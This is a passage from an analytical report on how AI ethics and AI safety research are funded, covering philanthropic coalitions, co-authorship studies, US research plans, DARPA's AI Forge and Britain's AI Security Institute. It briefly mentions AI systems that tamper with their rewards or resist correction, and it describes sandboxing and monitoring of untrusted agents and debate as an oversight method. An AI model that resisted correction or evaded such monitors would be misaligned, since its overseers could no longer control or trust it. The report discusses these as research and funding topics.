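| Democracy | Protect rights, free expression and access to trustworthy information | No |
| Education | Make AI in schools serve all students | Yes |
| Humanities and culture | Protect artists' work and their ownership of it | Yes |
| Labour and economy | Use AI to help workers instead of replacing them | Yes |
| Security | Hold those who build and use AI to high standards | No |

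Security is the area most likely to include technical safety work, but the two foundations that chair the coalition explained it differently. MacArthur gave driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples, while Omidyar Network cited risks in critical sectors such as climate and energy. Together, these descriptions could cover projects as different as a study of biased lending and research on hacking a power grid.

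The pooled fund announced its first grants in May 2026. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each:

- AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity and the Council on Foreign Relations work on policy.
- The Pulitzer Center trains and supports journalists who report on AI.
- Student Defense is writing guidance on AI for colleges, especially poorer ones.
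- The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice work with communities on the harm AI does.
- Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and campaigners together.
- Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past.

Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which Data & Society leads. It will begin with public discussions in libraries about how communities can influence the way AI is built and used. This brought the total to $8 million, and the coalition reserved $10 million more for an open call.

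All of these grants fund ethical-impact work, and none funds a method of controlling a model or giving it better goals. Much of the work is advocacy, journalism and organising rather than research. A heading in Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the aim as "Building Power, Not Just Commentary". Including the $500 million in a total for AI safety research would therefore overstate spending on ethics research.

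The ten equal grants also contrast with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's curves. The equal amounts suggest that the coalition thought more about whom to support than about how much each group could use, although they may simply have been the easiest for ten foundations to agree on.

The open call of September 2026 has more explicit criteria. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, lasting up to three years, for work in the United States. At those sizes, $10 million could pay for anything from 10 projects to 133. The people most affected by AI must set a project's goals and drive the work, and the project must take one of three approaches:

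- shaping the rules for AI, for example by organising workers around enforceable workplace standards;
- building AI on a community's own terms, including datasets, audits and tests that focus on people whom developers overlook;
- challenging AI that a community doesn't want, such as software that watches employees.

The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote particular AI tools, or do research without advancing "community leadership and action". A university project to measure racial bias in hiring software and publish the results would be typical ethics research, but it wouldn't qualify unless workers or jobseekers led it and meant to act on the findings. A laboratory testing whether people can switch off AI agents would fail for the same reason, and would probably also fall outside the three eligible areas. A union that wanted to audit its members' scheduling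 software would have a good chance, even if it used the same methods as a controllability laboratory.

In the announcement by Humanity AI (2026), Beth Goldberg, who directs the coalition, called the offer an invitation to "the communities living with AI's consequences". Katy Knight, the president of the Siegel endowment, said "AI's future isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers". The foundations also cite Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 55% wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives.

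The surveys support giving people more say, but they don't show that these grants will do so. It is hard to measure whether power has shifted, and the published criteria don't set a test for it. Knight's contrast is also too sharp, because even if a community votes to keep a chatbot from giving medical advice to children, somebody still has to work out how to make the chatbot follow that rule. Like the coalition, the OpenAI Foundation now funds community groups, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million in grants to 163 of them.

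### The quarrel over catastrophe

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the best-known case against the catastrophic-risk funders in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She had earlier lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models.

Gebru argued that donors in or near the effective altruism movement, including Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, came to see preventing an AI apocalypse as the world's most pressing problem. They also thought powerful AI was probably inevitable, so they paid people to build a beneficial version. Some of that money went to OpenAI, whose GPT-3 set off a race to build larger language models. More went to Anthropic, which raised $704 million, mostly from such donors. In her account, the race produced systems that spread hateful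 text, stereotypes and disinformation, and companies dropped safeguards to keep up with their rivals. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote, and she argued that this money drew researchers toward a hypothetical future and away from people whom AI was already harming.

Gebru makes two charges, which need different evidence. The first, that safety donors helped to create AI companies, is largely true and has become more serious as those companies have grown. But it concerns investments in companies more than research grants, and the race might have happened without those donors. Galactica, one of Gebru's examples of a harmful model, came from Meta, which had little need for effective altruists' money. The second, that money and attention for catastrophic risks displace work on present harms, is the one that matters for dividing a safety budget.

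Other critics share Gebru's priorities but do not attack effective altruism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said that people who praise AI as a saviour and people who fear it as an existential threat both miss the real questions of responsibility. They said they took long-term risks seriously too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* points out that AI could contribute to millions of deaths without being superintelligent, for instance if someone connected a flawed system to nuclear weapons. The essay concludes that work on present problems would also reduce the longer-term danger. That is a reason to start with present problems, but it also implies that the two kinds of work overlap.

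Defenders of catastrophic-risk funding start from the size of the possible harm. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. As the reply's title suggests, the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine whether a foundation should spend its next million dollars on preventing the disaster or on helping people wrongly refused a loan. The home insurance comparison in the Future of Life Institute's priorities document has the same limitation.

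They also argue that catastrophic risk is neglected. This was a strong argument in 2016, but it is a much weaker reason to prioritise work on catastrophic risk over ethics now that Coefficient Giving alone commits ten times Humanity AI's yearly average. Measuring neglect against AI developers, as Resolution does, supports more safety funding in general but doesn't favour either side.

The last part of the defence is that the two causes help each other, a view stated in the title of the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. An essay in Time gives the example of independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also reveal a system that escapes human control. A funder who cares about only one of these problems would still have reason to pay for auditors.

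The two causes do sometimes conflict. When projects in its open call use AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, and open-source models, because communities can shape and control them. But once the parameters are public, nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. A funder worried about catastrophic misuse may therefore see the openness that Humanity AI favors as a danger.

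Much of the disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the chance is negligible, money spent on preventing one is wasted even if it takes nothing from ethics, but if the chance is substantial, the money may be well spent even if ethics loses some funding. Whether this spending does take money from ethics is a separate question, on which researchers have found some evidence.

### Does one cause take from the other?

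Public attention is the easiest thing to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were from the United States and Britain, according to a summary by the university initiative DIZH. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

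People were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening stories make people forget about bias and jobs. They don't settle the question of funding, because money a foundation spends on one problem isn't available for another, even if people can worry about both. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

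*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also suggests that warnings of extinction do little to move the public. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Large donors' funding priorities have been nearly the reverse.

The funding record is mixed. Ethics funding has grown since 2017, as the coalitions' pledges show, and individual groups did not obviously lose funding when extinction risk dominated the news in the spring of 2023. Ford gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000.

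Growth in ethics funding doesn't rule out displacement, because it might have grown faster without competition from catastrophic risk. But displacement requires a donor who gave to catastrophic risk money that would otherwise have gone to ethics, and few of the largest donors fit that description. Ford has worked on inequality for decades. When Open Philanthropy chose AI, the alternatives it considered included malaria and farm animals, so those causes are more likely to have lost money than research on fair lending is.

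Displacement is much easier to find inside a single organisation. Holden Karnofsky ranked work on jobs and inequality below catastrophic risk in 2016, and none of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call concerned fairness. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit when it turned to security. A group that depends on such a funder can lose its support even while total funding for ethics is rising.

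Money may also draw people away from ethics. Gebru noted that a 2022 safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers and was sponsored by a fund of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. A student choosing a thesis topic would notice that much prize money. Testing this effect properly would require matching grants to researchers and tracking what they worked on afterwards. The available studies instead look at who writes with whom, and about what.

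### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that matched only by accident. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Judging by their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) were about both.

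The near tie between safety and ethics suggests that funding for work on catastrophic risk has not pushed ethics out of the conferences. But the count depends partly on which conferences were sampled. Two of the three specialist conferences focus on ethics and society, and the third, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, is much smaller.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

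It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but the arithmetic works. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these percentages imply about 277 between two safety researchers and 214 between two ethics researchers:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83%

If the same people had chosen their partners at random, the figure would have been about 51%, so the separation is real but less extreme than 83% sounds.

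The calculation also has no category for people who work on both subjects, who make up 51% of the authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out these authors' collaborations or to have assigned each author to one side. The 83% figure is therefore a fair description of the specialists, but not of the half of regular authors who work on both subjects.

The paper's claim that the link between the communities is fragile has less support. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. A few prolific people hold most of this network together, whichever two groups are compared. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the figure to zero with both the real and the random labels.

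Their measure of distance is more convincing. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. All these results measure co-authorship, and researchers may still read and use each other's work.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined the subjects of safety papers rather than their authors' connections. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including the Future of Life Institute's priorities document. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

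The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups of papers was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes because someone mislabelled its training data. The second largest was about a lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and systems that nobody can interpret. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, covered AI systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and it included the few papers that dealt directly with existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction, and resembles the safety engineering long practised in aviation and medicine.

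Their method partly explains this result. Searching for "robust" turns up many papers on robust classifiers. They acknowledge that their search missed much of the work on existential risk because it mostly excluded preprints, company reports and online forums. Although they rejected papers that gave no safety motive, some of those they included may be ordinary computer science with a safety label, which Open Philanthropy worried about in 2017.

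The two studies are compatible, because researchers can work on similar problems while seldom working together. Interpretability is the clearest case, since a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is deceiving people and an ethics researcher wants to know why it refused someone a loan. This makes controllability the easiest of the three kinds of work to fund without choosing between safety and ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think a broader idea of AI safety would bring more people and money into the field. It would also make totals for "AI safety" even harder to interpret, because a grant for cleaning up noisy data would count toward the same total as one for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

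Shared problems haven't brought ethics and safety researchers together, so a funder who wants them to cooperate will probably have to pay for it. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly. They also want ethics researchers to use interpretability tools in their audits, and safety researchers to involve the public in deciding which human values a system should follow.

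These proposals are sensible, and they also answer an objection to ethics funding described by Roytburg and Miller, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to act on. In a joint test, ethics researchers would have to specify what counts as fair, and safety researchers would have to specify whom the system is safe for. Joint tests would also be a better use of the money than grants that only require authors from both camps, since researchers can easily add a name to a paper without changing the work.

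## The United States government: research plans and grants

The American government has funded research on both AI ethics and AI safety, usually as separate goals. In its early plans, it justified both as public goods that companies would neglect. Since 2025 it has favored technical controllability, justifying this choice mainly by national security and competition with other countries.

### Two strategies in three plans

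The White House published a national plan for AI research in 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. Each version lists broad goals, called strategies, for all the agencies that fund research. In the opening letter of *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios explained that the plan set expectations for the government's whole portfolio but did not set research agendas for particular agencies. The plans are not budgets, so they show what officials thought important but not how much the government spent on it.

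In every version of the national AI research plan, Strategy 3 is to understand and address AI's ethical, legal and societal implications, and Strategy 4 is to make AI systems safe and secure. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), published by NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, includes ways to measure fairness, privacy, bias and accountability under Strategy 3, and the design of reliable and safe systems under Strategy 4. This is close to the division between ethical impact and controllability, but the 2023 summary puts explainability under Strategy 3, whereas the 2016 plan discussed it mainly under safety.

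The 2016 plan gave reasons to fund value alignment research under two of its strategies. Strategy 4, in a passage on long-term safety, called for systems able to infer their users' values and for goals that would persist when a system modified itself. The Future of Life Institute's priorities document had covered much the same topics a year earlier. Strategy 3 called for machines that follow ethical principles, and suggested a separate monitoring program to judge whether a system's planned actions were legal and ethical.

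The 2016 plan argued that companies underinvest in some research because it is a public good. If a company pays to develop a reliable test for biased software, its competitors can use the test too, so the company bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* likewise justifies public spending on problems that "other sectors will not address on their own".

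This is a good reason to fund research that helps everyone, but it doesn't justify everything under the two strategies. A company already has a reason to stop its product from failing in front of customers, but much less reason to study how the product affects people who never bought it, such as jobseekers rejected by an employer's software. If anything, the argument supports research on ethical impact more strongly than research on ordinary reliability.

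The 2019 update added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies and universities. The CCC Blog, run by a group of computing researchers, quotes the plan's argument that such partnerships bring in "pressing, real-world challenges faced by industry". This argument is somewhat at odds with the case for government funding of public goods, since companies can usually pay for research on their own challenges. A partnership makes more sense if companies contribute something universities lack, such as data or computing power.

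In 2023 officials judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. More than 60 individuals and organisations had commented on the plan, and most of them stressed the need to address ethical, legal and societal implications, according to JD Supra's *White House Announces Plan to Boost AI*. Many of the commenters came from research and civil society, so their priorities may differ from those of the public or AI developers.

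### Aligned to whom?

One comment came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank co-founded by Seth Baum, who had received a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute. The 2016 plan had called value alignment an open research area. In its *RFI Response* (2022), the think tank agreed, but asked: "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" A system that serves one person needs a fundamentally different design from one that serves society as a whole.

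The response gives the example of employers who use AI to process last-minute data and optimise staffing, which leaves low-wage workers with unpredictable schedules. Such software may be perfectly aligned with what the manager wants, but the workers' complaint is that nobody designed it to take their interests into account.

A technical method can help an AI system learn somebody's preferences, but it can't determine whose preferences should count. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wanted AI to serve the common good, which is hard to design for because people disagree about what it is. The 2023 plan's summary says AI systems should "reflect our nation's values", but Americans don't agree on what those values are.

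The institute also objected to treating ethics as an afterthought. It argued that ethics belongs in every strategy, because developers make ethical choices when they select an algorithm, decide how large a model to train, choose its data and put it to use. A model's size affects its energy consumption, for example, and a system trained only on English won't work for people who speak other languages. A separate heading for ethics still has some merit, because an agency that makes ethics part of every project may end up with no project devoted mainly to it.

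On safety, the institute warned that harm from AI could become more frequent as more people used it and more severe as they relied on it for more important tasks. It also argued that safer AI would bring economic benefits, because people could use it more widely and in more sensitive settings. These two points pull against each other. Suppose research halves the harm from each use of a system, and people respond by using it three times as often. Total harm then rises by half:

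0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The extra use may be worth it, but a funder that wants to reduce total harm needs to consider how its research will affect adoption.

### Fairness with Amazon, safety with Open Philanthropy

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a programme on each side of the plans' division, both with private partners.

| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2019 | 2023 |
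| Planned length | Three years | Two years |
| Public money | Up to $10 million | $15 million |
| Private money | Up to $10 million from Amazon | $5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Main kind of work | Ethical impact | Technical controllability |

These figures are commitments. If both programmes spent everything they planned, fairness research received about $6.7 million a year and safety research $10 million. The safety programme awarded $10.9 million in its first round, in 2023.

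The NSF's Fairness in AI programme paid university researchers to find and reduce bias, explain automated decisions and make systems accountable. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme funded research on whether systems that learn from data would remain safe, including in conditions their designers had not anticipated. Applicants had to define safety for their system and explain how they would establish it. The NSF excluded research that would improve safety only as a side effect of better general performance, which addressed Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research.

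The NSF chose the winners of both programmes by peer review, and its call for proposals on fairness stated that Amazon would have no role in the selection. This stopped the company from rejecting a critic's application, but a partner can still influence research before anyone applies by helping to decide which subjects get a programme.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made this objection in Nature in 2019, arguing that the NSF was lending Amazon its legitimacy in exchange for a sum that was trivial to the company, and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. Amazon sold AI products whose fairness researchers might want to question. It had an obvious interest in fairness being a technical problem that better software could fix, and much less interest in studies of whether some products should be sold.

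Open Philanthropy had no comparable product to sell, but it had strong views about which risks mattered. The NSF planned to spend three dollars on a subject the foundation favored for each dollar the foundation gave, compared with one for each of Amazon's dollars. The ratio exaggerates the foundation's influence if the NSF would have funded the research anyway. If it would not have, the gift moved public money from other research to a subject that no voter or legislator chose.

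Peer review protects the quality of the grants, but not the choice of topic. It would be better for the public funder to choose the topic openly before inviting partners to pay for it. Anyone could comment on the 2023 plan, which was a limited version of this approach.

### The 2025 Action Plan

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, changed the main reason for the research. The 2023 plan had promised to put "people and communities at the center" and to protect rights, safety and democratic values. The Action Plan's overall aim was for the United States to beat its rivals in AI.

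The Action Plan still made a case for controllability. It argued that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, so they can't reliably predict what it will do next, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A researcher worried about losing control of AI would accept this reasoning, but might conclude that nobody should use such systems yet. The Action Plan treated the problem as something to solve so that the military could use them.

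The Action Plan recommended that DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness (resistance to attack or unusual conditions). It also recommended that the next national research plan give priority to the same three subjects, and that several agencies organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, security flaws and human control over their use. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, had urged the government to include AI security and assurance (gathering evidence that a system is fit for its purpose) in both plans.

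The plan still covered ethical impact, but much more narrowly. It proposed research on how AI was changing the labour market. It kept a concern with political bias, and called for the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of ideological slant. But it dropped much of the concern with unequal treatment, and directed the federal standards agency to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

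In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling awards that it said no longer matched its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. This policy put a study of racial bias in hiring software at greater risk than a mathematical study of when two definitions of fairness conflict, although both are fairness research. In June a federal judge ordered the government to restore cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California.

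The three-year commitment to Fairness in AI had ended before the change of government, so the program itself was not cancelled. The larger loss may be the research that scientists no longer propose. Those who have seen colleagues lose awards will probably avoid the subject, and lists of cancelled grants don't include applications that were never written.

The NSF now calls its work in this area "super intelligence". Its *Super Intelligence* page presents the spending as a way to build a workforce that will "drive U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness".

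### AI Forge

The DARPA programme recommended in the Action Plan became AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF launched in June 2026. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name), the government body that tests commercial AI systems. University teams do the research, and AI companies are to supply computing power, models and advice.

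DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, revives the argument about neglect. It argues that national security needs AI that can work in life-or-death situations, connect safely to old equipment and act faster than people can supervise it, and that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is convincing for a system that must keep files at different levels of secrecy apart, which few ordinary customers need. It is less convincing for protection against hackers, since any company that sells AI agents to banks has commercial reasons to work on it.

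The guide sets out 15 research challenges. The table sorts them by the same rule as the 2015 grants above, with a separate column for challenges also meant to make AI more capable.

| Area | Challenges | Controllability | Controllability and alignment | Partly capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Control | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
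| Total | 15 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

The challenge closest to value alignment is that models may learn the wrong goal, either because their designers specified it badly or because a goal that worked in training fails in new conditions. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute gave Thomas Dietterich $200,000 for a similar idea.

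Two of the challenges, AI systems that do scientific research and systems that keep learning while in use, are partly about capability. DARPA argues that the military benefits of systems that keep learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such learning secure. An enemy could feed a system misleading data over time, so researchers would need ways to tell an attack from a real change in the world and to remove the bad data's influence without retraining the whole model. The research could make these systems safer, but it would also remove an obstacle to using them.

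Most of the other challenges are ordinary controllability research, though often demanding. One concerns sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an AI agent can do. DARPA wants designers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy. The safest arrangement is to check every action in advance, but this can be too slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check lasts two seconds, checking them all takes more than five and a half hours. If only 1% of the actions are dangerous enough to need approval in advance, those checks take 200 seconds, and monitors can review the rest afterwards. This requires a person or program to correctly identify the dangerous 1%.

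None of the challenges is mainly about ethical impact. The closest is finding the cause of a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions, so that operators can assign responsibility. The guide also mentions privacy, but none of its challenges covers discrimination, employment or the rights of people affected by military or intelligence systems.

The answer to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's question is also fairly clear in AI Forge. DARPA defines control as making systems "reliably execute human intent", and in most of the control challenges the human is the operator. By this definition, a surveillance system that does exactly what an intelligence officer intends would be well controlled, whatever the people under surveillance think. Such research can prevent accidents and stop an AI system from acting on its own goals, but it does not protect against an operator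 with bad goals.

### Who chooses the projects

Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 and agreed with other officials on the challenges. This group was very different from the researchers and civil society organisations that had commented on the 2023 plan, and produced very different priorities.

DARPA tells the companies on its *AI Forge* page that taking part will improve their credibility in national security, give them access to leading university researchers and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. Verification will help officials decide which AI products are safe enough to buy. Companies know a great deal about how their models fail, so excluding them would be foolish, but they shouldn't have the final say on tests that their own products must pass.

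*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the selection process. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, collects a short proposal from each university and sends it to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and must demonstrate the results to the council.

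A university may submit only one proposal per cycle, addressing one challenge. This stops a few large institutions from submitting a large share of the proposals, but the second-best idea at a university with 20 strong AI groups may be better than the best idea at another university. Project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents can take part in other roles with approval.

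Winners are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anybody use and adapt it. This is the strongest safeguard against a company keeping the benefits for itself, and it makes the research a public good in the sense of the 2016 plan. It also weakens the argument from national competition, because a rival country can use a published method for controlling AI agents as easily as an American company can. That wider access is an advantage for anyone worried about AI accidents in general.

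DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to its initial request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing, and the second offers about the same amount for one year. Coefficient Giving gave as much to technical AI safety in 2025 as 105 awards of that size would provide. The grants are generous for a university team, but one year is short for research that DARPA calls foundational, and years shorter than a doctorate.

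Nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information. The first cycle has closed, but GovSignals listed no active projects in August 2026, and DARPA does not appear to have named any winners by early November. Universities had until November 6 to submit proposals for the second cycle, according to Manifund.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine topics for the second cycle, down from 15. Assurance is now a fourth area, alongside interpretability, control and robustness. It includes checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, and deciding whether a system still deserves trust after its mission has changed. Control has a new topic on AI systems that do research and development by themselves. DARPA plans to revise the topics every six months so the programme can respond quickly to new dangers. At that pace,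 it will choose new topics before the previous winners have finished their work.

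## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and ARIA

Two public bodies founded in 2023 direct Britain's best-known spending on AI safety. The AI Security Institute tests AI companies' models and funds research on making them safe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky projects, including one that aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. Both bodies focus heavily on controllability, as does America's AI Forge. ARIA's project also raises the question of how far people can control a system more capable than themselves.

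### From safety to security

The institute grew out of the government's £100 million AI taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was the first such body with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* and a companion article, both published by The Independent when the remit changed.

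On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His department added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also gave an economic reason, saying that the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025).

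The official accounts are hard to reconcile. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, yet Sunak had explicitly mentioned bias. If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the institute can't have been spending much on bias, so ethics researchers lost a mandate but little funding.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias. AI Now objected to the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that the most advanced models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence could threaten national security. Ministers should have found that objection awkward, because AI Now was judging the policy by their own standard of national security.

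The new remit still covers present-day harm to ordinary people, such as fraud and child abuse. The harms it excludes are mostly unintended, such as discrimination by hiring software, but it keeps the unintended danger posed by AI models themselves. A statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

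### The institute's budget

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The last four years total £240 million, or about 0.4% of the department's research budget for that period. The department described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", although a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise.

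That plan changed after a year, when the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, equal to half the four-year total, to test new systems and develop technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the sum but not the number of years it covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

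The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber-defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Most of this £295 million is for defending Britain against misuse of AI or for using AI as a defence, so including it in a total for research on controlling AI systems would be misleading. The package also set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which counts as ethical impact.

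The institute makes fairly small grants of its own. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and systems such as financial markets and healthcare from failures caused by AI. A £5 million Challenge Fund, also capped at £200,000 per project, funds research on misuse and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

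### Who pays for ethics research

Most public money for AI ethics in Britain comes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Its main programme on the subject is Responsible AI UK, a £31 million network led from the University of Southampton. One of the network's largest projects, based in Glasgow, is developing ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems that affect them. Another, at Northumbria University, studies how police and courts should use software that gives only probabilities as answers. A third, at Queen Mary University of London, examines the limits of language models in medicine and law.

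The £31 million would fund the AI Security Institute for about six months at its planned 2026/27 budget. According to the UK government, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI research of all kinds for 2026 to 2030, but that total does not show how much will go to ethics.

A security body can reasonably leave bias to universities, and the researchers gain some independence from ministers' security priorities. But AI companies let the institute test some models before release, and few academics who study bias have such access. A grant can pay for their time, but it doesn't oblige companies to let them test unreleased models.

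### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", in a statement quoted by DIGIT. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, now makes much the same argument that alignment is neglected.

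Despite the name, the project's research agenda covers two kinds of work. One is preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, which is a problem of controllability. The other is designing systems that don't try in the first place, which is closer to value alignment. The agenda draws on an unusually wide range of fields, including cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, as well as interpretability and AI control.

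Complexity theory, the study of how much work a computation requires, is a good example of why. It has long dealt with a weak checker who must decide whether to believe a much more powerful machine. In 2018 Irving and two colleagues proposed using similar ideas in a method called debate. Suppose an AI system presents a calculation with 1,024 steps, too many for a person to check, and a second system says the answer is wrong. The first system states the result it had reached halfway through. If the second accepts that result, the mistake must be in the second half. If not, it must be in the first. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds one step is left:

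1,024 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1

When a second system claims that a step in the first system's reasoning is wrong, a person checks that step to see which system is right. But the method works only if the second system can find the mistake and reports it, and many real decisions don't break down into steps that a person can check. Funding theorists makes sense because they can work out which tasks a method like this covers before anyone relies on it.

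The fund combines public, charitable and company money. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the original backers, including the British and Canadian institutes, UKRI and ARIA on the public side, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million in cash and for computing credits. Private investors also offer venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions", as quoted in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Venture capital suits a monitoring product that companies might buy much better than it suits theoretical research.

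OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund in February 2026, and it grew to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up nearly half of the increase, according to the UK government. Company money on this scale raises questions about independence, even though a public body leads the fund.

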